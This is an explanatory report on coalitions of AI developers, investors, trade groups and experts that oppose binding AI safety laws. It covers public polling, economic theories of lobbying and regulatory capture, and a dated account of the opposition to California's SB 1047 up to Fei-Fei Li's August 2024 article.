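# Industry-backed expert coalitions and opposition to binding AI safety rules

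## What binding AI safety rules are, and who fights over them

A binding AI safety rule is a legal duty on AI developers that a public authority or a court can enforce. Since 2023, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and Washington have proposed such duties for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The proposals would require those companies to test their models, publish safety plans, report accidents or admit outside auditors. Small coalitions of developers, investors, trade associations and sympathetic experts have opposed many of these proposals. Some became law anyway. Others were weakened or defeated, including California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

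### What the polls measure

That record is at odds with American public opinion. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, 68% said the government has done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too little, but 58% of Republicans said so too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% of Americans support requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" (the press release's wording), and 9% oppose it.

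Both questions, though, were about the general direction of policy and left out details that legislators vote on, such as which companies a law would cover, who would enforce it and what the penalty would be. Someone who told Annenberg that the government had done too little could still side with the industry on a particular bill. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% said the federal government should take the lead on AI, 15% said the states should, and 33% were not sure. So far, all US laws on the most capable models are state laws, so a campaign to replace them with one federal standard can appeal to the same public that wants more regulation.

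Poll answers about competition with China depend a good deal on the question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans want the country to develop AI faster than China does, but also want AI companies to slow down. An AP-NORC poll instead asked people to rate a list of government priorities. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

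*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found 66% in favor of more regulation and 12% in favor of less, but AI ranked behind inflation and the economy as a priority. A legislator who votes against a safety bill therefore probably loses few votes over it.

### What a binding rule requires

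The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump and officials from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord in September 2026 under which the companies would "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it may face embarrassment but breaks no law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety plan, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company protects unreleased models from theft. The company decides most of the content, and the law sets no level of danger at which a release becomes illegal. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the statute as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into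 something the public can enforce. That seems right, and the law's origin in voluntary commitments also explains why it is fairly mild. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company required to write a plan.

A testing duty goes further by requiring the developer to do something to the model itself. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. *Recital 114*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that this should happen in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that the testers may be company staff or outsiders.

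SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the state within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, allowed 72 hours in the version the state Senate passed. Both texts exempt the reports from public-records requests and provide for anonymised summaries instead, so outside researchers would learn rather little about any single incident.

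Illinois also requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state to do so. The Senate's version barred the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and barred the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result. The audit requirement begins in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

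SB 53's whistleblower protection forbids a developer from punishing an employee who warns the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger to public safety. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Finally, liability rules determine who pays for harm. A strong rule would let a hospital sue a developer whose model had shut down the hospital's computers. The state laws create no such right. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York statutes expressly bar private lawsuits brought under them, and that California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general, although whistleblowers there can sue over retaliation.

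### Which models and companies the rules cover

Lawmakers want these duties to fall on a few companies, so they apply them to frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so most laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which the rule applies. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the EU's threshold as 10^25 operations, ten times lower, and explains that the law can also cover a model with an equivalent impact.

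Ten thousand chips running nonstop, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would cross the European threshold in under 12 days and the Californian one in about 116.

A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can work out in advance whether the law will apply, but computation is only a proxy for danger. A developer may find a way to build a risky model with less computation, and as training runs grow, a fixed threshold will cover models that are no longer near the frontier. Legislators acknowledged both problems in SB 53. They found that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and they required a yearly review of the definitions, which must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

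California also considers a company's size, and requires the safety plan only from a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue including affiliates exceeds $500 million. A smaller company that passes the compute threshold has lighter duties, mainly to provide a basic report with each new model and to report incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in ways such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading human control.

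Open-weight models complicate binding safety rules. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. Researchers and start-ups can then use a powerful tool without asking permission, and large companies lose some of their control over the market. But the developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them, so any duty to monitor or shut down a model is hard to meet after release. The EU took a middle course by exempting free open-source models from some documentation duties, but not from the evaluation and risk duties for the most powerful models (Hogan Lovells, *The EU AI Act*, 2024).

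### The parties

Large developers have the most obvious stake, since the rules apply to them, but they do not act as a bloc. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 in Illinois, the Daily Herald reported. A company may back a rule because it thinks the rule is wise, because it already complies, or because compliance will cost a rival more. The last motive leads to accusations of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms' influence causes rules to serve them rather than the public. Opponents of safety laws make that accusation about as readily as supporters do.

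Most start-ups fall below the thresholds, but many build products on models that larger companies publish or rent out, and they worry that rules on those models will cut off their supply. Venture investors own stakes in many start-ups, and sometimes in a large developer too, which gives a single investment firm reason to pay for a political campaign that no start-up could afford alone. Trade associations lobby for groups of companies and can oppose a bill without any member having to do so under its own name. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, for example, counts Amazon, Google and Meta among its members.

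Mixed bodies are harder to classify. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 with universities, start-ups and research organisations, promotes open AI development. A university laboratory in such a body may support open models for reasons unrelated to Meta's revenue. Think tanks are also hard to classify. The Cato Institute is libertarian and tends to distrust regulation of any industry; its *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) favours market responses over government ones even for AI-made disinformation. Whether a think tank also takes money from AI companies has to be established separately.

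The same goes for academics. An industry-aligned expert is a specialist who supports a position that firms also hold, whatever their motive. Their agreement with a company is not evidence that the company paid for their support. Some of these experts have company shares, research grants or jobs in the industry, and others have no ties to it.

Supporters of regulation organise in much the same way. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. A few large donors fund much of the wider AI safety field, among them Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grantmaker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Both camps now also fund super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or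 coordinate with them. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Intercept, observes that the side calling for tougher rules also has a transparency problem.

### Where a bill can stop

All these parties direct their efforts at veto points, the stages at which one person or body can stop or rewrite a proposal.

A bill in a US state legislature can first be stopped in committee, where the chair can decline to call a vote. If the bill has costs for the state, it often has to pass a budget committee as well. The full chamber then votes, and a bill that passes goes through the same steps in the second chamber. The first chamber must agree to any changes the second makes. The governor can then sign or veto the bill, and in New York can also negotiate amendments after both chambers have voted. If the bill becomes law,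 opponents may still challenge it in court.

SB 315 moved slowly through the Illinois Senate and then quickly through the House. It entered the Senate in January 2025 and crossed to the House on 21 May 2026, according to BillTrack50's legislative tracking page, *IL SB0315*. It reached a House committee on 26 May and passed on 29 May, so people had eight days to check claims about the Senate's version before the final vote. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

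Bills can stall at more points in Congress. Committee chairs and party leaders control what reaches a vote, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each. Sponsors sometimes avoid some of these steps by attaching a proposal to a bill that Congress considers essential, such as the annual defence bill.

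Veto points in Congress favour whoever opposes new legislation, which is not always the industry. Companies that dislike state AI laws want federal law to override them, known as preemption, and this requires Congress to pass a bill. A federal floor would set a minimum and let stricter state rules stand, while a ceiling would displace them. California's SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress can override it.

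Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, each amend the proposal and must then agree on one text, usually in closed negotiations. Four or more governments representing over 35% of the EU's population can block it in the Council. After a law is adopted, guidelines and codes of practice still specify what it requires, and the Commission can propose amending it. The Commission's *Article 51* page already marks where a later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has amended the AI Act.

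### Five questions for each case

To compare fights in such different places, one has to ask the same things of each.

1. Who joined? Open letters, testimony and lobbying registers name the participants. Their funding, jobs and investments usually have to come from other records.
2. When did they act? An objection in committee leaves time for a reply, and a private appeal to a governor in the last week may not.
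3. What did they argue? Technical arguments deserve an answer on their merits, whoever makes them.
4. Who had a stake? The thing to look for is a concentrated interest, a large stake that few parties hold, each with enough to gain from political action to pay for it.
5. What could outsiders check? A checkable claim is one that they can test against a text, a dataset or a stated method before the decision.

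Participants skip the last question most often. If an opponent of SB 53 had said that it would force every AI start-up to publish a safety plan, a reader could have refuted this in a few minutes by finding the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue test in the bill. If the same opponent had said that the bill would drive developers out of California, that might have been true, but nobody could have tested it before the vote unless the opponent had published an estimate and the method behind it.

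## Why a small group can win, and when false claims pay

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want more regulation of AI, but hardly any will write to a legislator about a compute threshold. Nearly all the companies that a bill covers will send someone to lobby on it. Olson (1965) explained this kind of difference in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He assumed only that people pursue their own interests sensibly, not that voters are lazy or politicians corrupt, and argued that a large group of such people will usually fail to pursue an interest they all share.

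### Five firms and 39 million residents

Suppose a state considers a hypothetical safety bill that would cost each of five AI developers $40 million. The bill would be worth $20 to each of the state's 39 million residents, for example by making an expensive accident less likely. The developers would lose $200 million in total, and the residents would gain $780 million, almost four times as much.

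Suppose a bill would cost each of five developers $40 million, and a serious lobbying campaign against it costs $10 million. One developer would pay for the campaign alone if it cut the bill's chance of passing by more than 25 percentage points, since a quarter of $40 million is $10 million. If all five share the cost, each pays $2 million, and the campaign is worth it to each of them if it cuts the bill's chance by more than 5 points.

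The residents could match that campaign for about 26 cents each. As a group, they would gain if this raised the bill's chances of passing by more than about 1.3 percentage points. But a resident who keeps the 26 cents still gets the $20 if the bill passes, and one contribution is too small to affect whether it does. So self-interested residents give nothing.

Olson gave three reasons why large groups do badly. As a group grows, each member receives a smaller share of whatever the group wins. Any one member, or handful of members, is also less likely to gain enough to cover the cost of the effort. Finally, organising costs more when more people are involved. Asking 39 million people for 26 cents each would probably cost more than they would give.

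Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to bear the whole cost alone. In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains that much, but the members can see who isn't contributing, so they may still reach an agreement. The five developers are a privileged or an intermediate group, depending on how well the campaign works. The residents are a "latent" group, in which nobody notices whether anyone else contributes. A latent group acts only when someone coerces its members or offers them a separate reward for joining, such as a professional association's journal.

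Small groups have free riders too. Each developer considers only its own $40 million when it decides what to spend, so the five will lobby less than their joint interest would justify. The member with the most at stake also tends to pay a disproportionate share. Olson cited the political scientist V. O. Key, who found that in almost half of trade associations a few members paid nearly 50 per cent of the cost. When a trade association opposes an AI bill, its membership list may overstate how many companies care about the bill.

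Olson argued that an industry has an advantage on a narrow question because it is often the only organised party, but that business as a whole is a latent group like any other. The National Association of Manufacturers drew about half its money from 5 per cent of its members and failed to stop many of the laws it opposed. By the same reasoning, AI developers should find it easier to lengthen a deadline for incident reports than to win a national fight over who may regulate AI, because that fight draws in other organised groups.

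Olson also considered his theory "not particularly useful" for philanthropic organisations. In AI policy, a rich donor who worries about catastrophic accidents can pay for a campaign that 39 million residents will not fund. The AI safety grants that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund are an example. Such funding gives the wider public a lobby, but the donor chooses its priorities, which may differ from the public's.

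### From lobbying to regulation

George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, because the state can do things the industry cannot, such as keeping out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not admitted a new airline to the main national routes since its creation in 1938.

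Stigler's theory does not easily explain why an industry would spend money to avoid regulation. Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) helps by adding a politician who needs support from both the industry and the public. In Peltzman's model, the politician's support rises with the industry's profits and falls as consumer prices rise. The politician raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support among consumers as it gained from producers. The resulting price is normally between the competitive price and the monopoly price.

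Peltzman's model suggests that an AI safety bill will often pass in a weakened form, which fairly describes SB 53, since it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. But almost any compromise fits the model, so a compromise is poor evidence that the industry bought it.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave a more useful guide to when the public side wins. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few parties or on many. This report adds the AI examples to illustrate his scheme.

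| | A few parties pay | Many people pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A few parties benefit** | Interest-group politics: organised sides fight each other, as publishers and AI developers do over training data | Client politics: a small group wins a favour that few others notice, such as a tax break for data centres |
| **Many people benefit** | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to mobilise the public against an organised opponent, as with a duty to test frontier models | Majoritarian politics: broad opinion decides, as with state pensions |

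Wilson pointed out that laws like a testing duty do pass when a skilled advocate takes them up, often after a scandal or a disaster, though Olson's theory alone would suggest they are hopeless. Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s is the usual example. In the AI cases, it therefore matters whether the bill had a determined sponsor and whether a recent event had frightened the public.

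People can disagree about where a bill belongs in Wilson's table. Opponents of an AI safety bill tend to say its costs fall on many people, through lost jobs, more expensive software or slower research, while supporters say it affects only a few very rich companies. If the opponents are right, the bill belongs in a different box, and the five developers in the example have more allies than one would expect from the numbers.

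### Why an official would believe a lobbyist

Lobbyists use money to get meetings with officials, where they mostly talk. Economists have puzzled over why officials should believe anything they say.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied claims that are free to make and that nobody can verify. Suppose a bill would harm developers by some amount between 0 and 100, every amount is equally likely, and only the lobbyist knows the true one. The official wants to soften the bill by exactly that amount, while the lobbyist always wants 10 points more. The official then can't rely on an exact figure, because a lobbyist who knew that the harm was 40 would report 50, and the official would expect the exaggeration.

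A vaguer message can still work, such as one that reports only whether the harm is above or below 30. The official softens the bill by 15 if the lobbyist says "below" and by 65 if the lobbyist says "above", which are the midpoints of the two ranges. A lobbyist who knows that the harm is exactly 30 wants 40 points of softening, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so neither message is better for them. The lobbyist prefers to say "below" when the harm is under 30 and "above" when it is over 30, so the report is honest.

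The official learns only a little. If the lobbyist wanted 25 or more extra points, no unverifiable message would be credible. A developer that would oppose a bill under any circumstances is in roughly the same position when it makes claims about costs without evidence.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), assumed instead that lobbyists can prove what they report and can withhold facts but not invent them. For example, complying with a rule might cost a company $1 million, $5 million or $20 million, and the company wants an official to believe the cost is high. A company facing $20 million will disclose its cost. The official then infers from silence that the cost is lower, so a company facing $5 million also has a reason to disclose, to avoid being taken for a $1 million company. Only a company facing $1 million has no reason to disclose,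 so the official can infer that cost from silence.

This works only if the official knows the company has the figures and is suspicious when it withholds them. The official can be much more trusting when there are rival lobbyists. If the developer has the evidence that costs are high and an advocacy group has the evidence that they are low, each will publish what helps its side, and the official will hear both.

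Frontier AI often does not meet that condition. A developer knows what its internal tests found and what its safety staff cost, but its critics usually do not, so they have nothing to publish in reply. Disclosure laws would supply some of the missing evidence, but legislators have to decide whether to pass those laws without it.

### When a false claim pays

In most real lobbying, the lobbyist doesn't prove a claim, but the official can check it with some effort by asking staff or calling an independent expert. Eric Rasmusen modelled this in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (1993) and found that the official investigates some of the time and that some of the claims are false.

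A simpler version shows why. Let a lobbyist gain G if a false claim succeeds and lose R, in reputation and future access, if the official catches it. Let q be the chance that the official checks. Assume for now that a check always exposes a false claim and that without a check the claim always succeeds. The average return from lying is then

(1 − q)G − qR

which is positive whenever q is below G/(G + R). With G = 10 and R = 5 the threshold is 10/15, or two thirds. An official who checks half of all claims leaves the liar an average profit of 2.5. An official who checks 80% of them imposes an average loss of 2.

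The larger the penalty, the less often officials need to check claims to deter lying. If R were 40, a 20% chance of a check would be enough. A company that returns to the same committee every year has more to lose than a coalition that forms to fight one bill and then dissolves, so officials have reason to check the coalition's claims more often. They are also less likely to check a claim made at the last minute.

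The quality of the check matters even more than its frequency. If a check exposes only half of false claims, then with G = 10 and R = 5, lying yields an average gain of 2.5 even when the official checks every claim. In the extreme case, the claim is an untestable forecast, such as an exodus of developers from the state, and a check can't expose it at all.

Checking is expensive, so officials do not check every warning. If a check uses $20,000 of staff time and acting on a false warning would do $200,000 of damage, checking is worth the money only when more than one warning in ten is false. If lobbyists never lied, officials would stop checking, and lobbyists could then gain by lying. Constant lying would lead officials to check every warning, which would remove that gain. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour when exactly one warning in ten is false and officials check two thirds of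 all warnings.

Raising the penalty lets the official check less often but leaves the share of false warnings at one in ten, while making checks cheaper reduces that share. If requiring lobbyists to attach their data and method cut the cost of a check to $2,000, only one warning in a hundred would be false. That is a good reason to make groups publish the workings behind a cost estimate, and to study what evidence reaches regulators through public comments, as *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) does.

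The model covers only deliberate lies. A lobbyist who believes a wrong forecast will repeat it whatever the penalty. Advocates of regulation face the same incentives as the industry if they exaggerate a danger to get a bill passed.

Frequent lying also makes honest warnings useless. In a hypothetical set of 100 bills, 20 really would drive developers away. The lobbyist warns about all 20 and about a share, f, of the 80 harmless ones. The chance that a given warning is true is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8f), by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

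| Share of harmless bills that draw a warning | Total warnings | Chance that a warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100% |
| 10% | 28 | 71% |
| 50% | 60 | 33% |
| 100% | 100 | 20% |

In the last row the warning adds no information, because the legislator already knew that 20 bills in 100 were harmful. A sensible legislator would ignore all the warnings, including the 20 that were true. An honest company in an industry that warns about every bill has a strong reason to publish its evidence, since legislators no longer trust its word alone.

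### Bootleggers, Baptists and the charge of capture

So far the industry has been the side resisting regulation, but many opponents of AI safety laws say that large developers want these laws because they would burden smaller rivals.

The economist Bruce Yandle gave this kind of coalition its name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers liked the same bans because they closed the legal competition for a day, so the two groups did not have to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to support those politicians.

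Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm invests in AI companies, applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers. The labels fit his own side equally well. An academic who opposes a bill because they are committed to open science could be a Baptist, and a fund that owns shares in companies building on open-weight models could be a bootlegger. On either side, showing that some supporters stand to profit does not settle whether the sincere ones are right.

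Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes the charge more carefully. He is a law professor who thinks that general-purpose law, such as negligence and fraud law, can handle most harms from AI. He argues that legislators who write special rules for a technology need technical advice, and that the best-informed advisers work for the dominant companies. Those companies can then recommend their own internal practices as the legal standard, knowing that rivals will struggle to meet it.

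Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators hurried to pass it to head off a privacy ballot initiative that a real-estate developer had paid for. Dickinson says that industry lobbyists helped soften the text and that large firms could absorb the compliance costs more easily than small ones. He also accepts that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights.

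The example shows both that lobbying can weaken a law and that a law, even a strict one, can protect incumbents by burdening small rivals more than large ones. Evidence of the first effect does not establish the second. An AI bill can limit the second effect by exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 partly does with its $500 million revenue test. Size remains some advantage above that threshold, because a fixed compliance cost of $5 million would take 1% of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue but 0.01% from one with $50 billion.

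Even some critics of central regulation doubt that the bootlegger story describes this industry. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues against a single government regulator and prefers competing private bodies whose certification would protect developers from some lawsuits. But he concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades.

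He worries more about other professions. Lawyers, doctors or teachers could use an AI regulator to limit competition from AI, for example by persuading it to require a licensed human to review any AI output that competes with their work. This risk is real with a general regulator, whose powers could reach every use of AI. It seems smaller with a narrow law on catastrophic accidents, which gives a regulator little power over legal advice or teaching.

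### What policy experts reported in early 2024

Most of this theory predates modern AI. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked people in AI policy which channels of influence companies were using. The study describes an earlier period, since its 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024, when no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

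Most of the interviewees worked at universities, research organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staff. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each person a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that named it as important |
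|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status, technical or social | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

These are counts of opinions from a small, non-random sample, so they cannot show how much any channel changed a law. The ranking is probably also out of date. Only four interviewees named donations and gifts as important, but the interviews took place before the large AI super PACs existed.

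Several interviewees described companies withholding information that officials needed, and one pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Rival lobbyists could not have supplied that information. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared arguing with them to disputing military statistics with the military. Yet legislators do need technical detail, and Wei and colleagues say clearly that industry expertise can improve a law.

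The same staffer observed that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Interviewees mentioned advisory boards, endowed professorships and university partnerships as ways to do this. The influence is subtle because every expert involved may be sincere and independent, but the company's money still changes which experts have the time and standing to testify.

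The interviews offer little support for the charge that large developers want regulation in order to shut out rivals. Only three interviewees mentioned using policy to affect competition. One thought the idea made no sense when a training run could cost a billion dollars, which is already a barrier to entry. Another doubted it because developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully, which is no longer true. Most interviewees feared weak rules, or none, more than excessive ones. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

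### When someone has shown capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set out a demanding test for claims of regulatory capture in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture should first state what the public interest required, specifically enough that evidence could prove the statement wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and took action that plausibly caused it.

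If the state in the earlier example dropped an annual audit from its bill after the five developers objected, a critic could meet the first condition with a published estimate that the audit's benefits exceeded its costs, and the second by comparing the two versions of the bill. The third is harder to meet because legislators may have dropped the audit for another reason, such as a lack of qualified auditors in the state or a veto the governor had already promised. To rule this out, the critic would need dated drafts, records of meetings, or testimony about what the legislators had planned to do before the developers objected.

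Lists of lobbying activity show what companies tried to do, but Carpenter's test also requires evidence that it worked. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mapped industry attempts to influence AI regulation and found that one of the most common arguments was that regulation stifles innovation. The paper is good evidence of those attempts, but Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of big tobacco and big pharma* quotes one of the researchers, Zeerak Talat, as saying that they could not draw a causal link between attempts at corporate capture and citizens' loss of influence.

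Carpenter and his co-editor David Moss also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the regulation's benefits without eliminating them. By Dickinson's own account, the California privacy law would be weak capture at most. Strong capture is a reason to repeal a law, but weak capture is usually a reason to repair it.

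For AI, even the first condition is difficult. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and got 14 different goals, including innovation, legal certainty and preventing harm. Two careful researchers who started from different goals could disagree about whether deleting an audit requirement harmed the public.

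## California's SB 1047: who opposed it and when

The fight over SB 1047 left more dated documents than most lobbying campaigns do, so one can ask some of Carpenter's questions about it. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Opponents lost every recorded vote on it before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The final version of the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations in training. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether a model could cause a disaster such as a mass-casualty attack, be able to shut down models they controlled, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care.

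### From February to July

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help to write and promote it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode. Before the first hearing, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed labour organisations and "a host of tech companies" in support. The opponents they listed were a coalition of industry associations and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group.

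These early opponents addressed the committees, but FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows no committee member voting against the bill until July.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
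| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

By mid-July the opposition had grown far beyond the trade groups. Fortune (2024) reported that Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice had not expected such a large counter-offensive. Andrew Ng, a well-known computer scientist who also runs a venture fund for AI start-ups, told the magazine that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI, but that SB 1047 was not one of them.

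The start-up incubator Y Combinator raised its objections with Wiener directly. In late July he went to its headquarters to defend the bill before its chief executive, Garry Tan, and a roomful of technologists, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report that GovTech carried. Tan said afterwards that he had not changed his mind. He and others had said the bill could send developers to jail, emphasizing a clause under which a developer could face perjury charges over a false safety certificate.

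The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign against SB 1047, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece that strongly favours the bill. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen presented himself as an advocate for "little tech" (start-ups). Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, had also objected by mid-August.

### August, and the turn to the governor

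On 7 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, where it holds expensive bills and decides on them together. This was the last committee to consider the bill, so it was the last chance for a few legislators to kill it quietly. On 15 August the committee passed it with major amendments, many of which the AI developer Anthropic had suggested.

The amendments removed the threat of perjury charges and scrapped a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. According to Tech Policy Press, they also lowered the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. A company that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model would have no duties under the bill. Opponents had therefore won several concessions by mid-August, including the removal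 of the clause that Tan had attacked most effectively.

Hardly any of the bill's opponents changed their position. Instead, they turned to Governor Newsom before either chamber had held its final vote. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to him on 15 August, the day of the committee's decision. OpenAI declared its opposition on 21 August and wanted the matter left to the federal government. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Newsom on 22 August.

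On 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote, eight organisations asked Newsom to veto the bill. They included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the libertarian-leaning TechFreedom and the start-up group Engine, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). A joint letter on the website of the trade association NetChoice (2024) acknowledged that supporters had amended the bill in good faith but objected that it still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, led another coalition that wrote to Newsom on 6 September, three days before he formally received the bill.

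Appealing to the governor was sensible because he could veto the bill alone, while defeating it on the floor would have required changing dozens of legislators' minds. The bill had passed the Senate in May with only one vote against it. The Assembly majority was also too small to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber. That meant 54 of the Assembly's 80 members, and the bill had 48.

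Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also opposed the bill because it feared that smaller groups that build on open models would be shut out. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024) that Mozilla wanted AI regulation and that California could lead on it. Most of Mozilla's income comes from a search agreement with Google, which also opposed the bill. But Mozilla had supported open software for decades before this dispute, so its position is hard to explain by that income alone.

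Researchers at the University of California and Caltech published open letters against the bill, as did the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched. Ion Stoica, who directs a computing laboratory at Berkeley, was among the academic critics in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Stoica also co-founded Databricks, which has released an open-weight model. Many academics without a company of their own had a professional reason to worry, because they study models they could never afford to train.

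### Fei-Fei Li's article and its use in Congress

The best-documented case of an expert reaching the governor began with an article in *Fortune* on 6 August 2024 by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-directs the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, Li (2024) argued that SB 1047 would punish developers for other people's misuse, "shackle" open-source development through a mandatory kill switch, and cripple academic research. She said she was not against AI legislation and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill.

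The next day, CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* repeated the argument for the chamber's readers. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener the same day with her own objections. By 9 August, CalChamber (2024) was presenting the bill's critics together under a headline that mentioned both "Tech Experts" and a "Leading Calif. Democrat".

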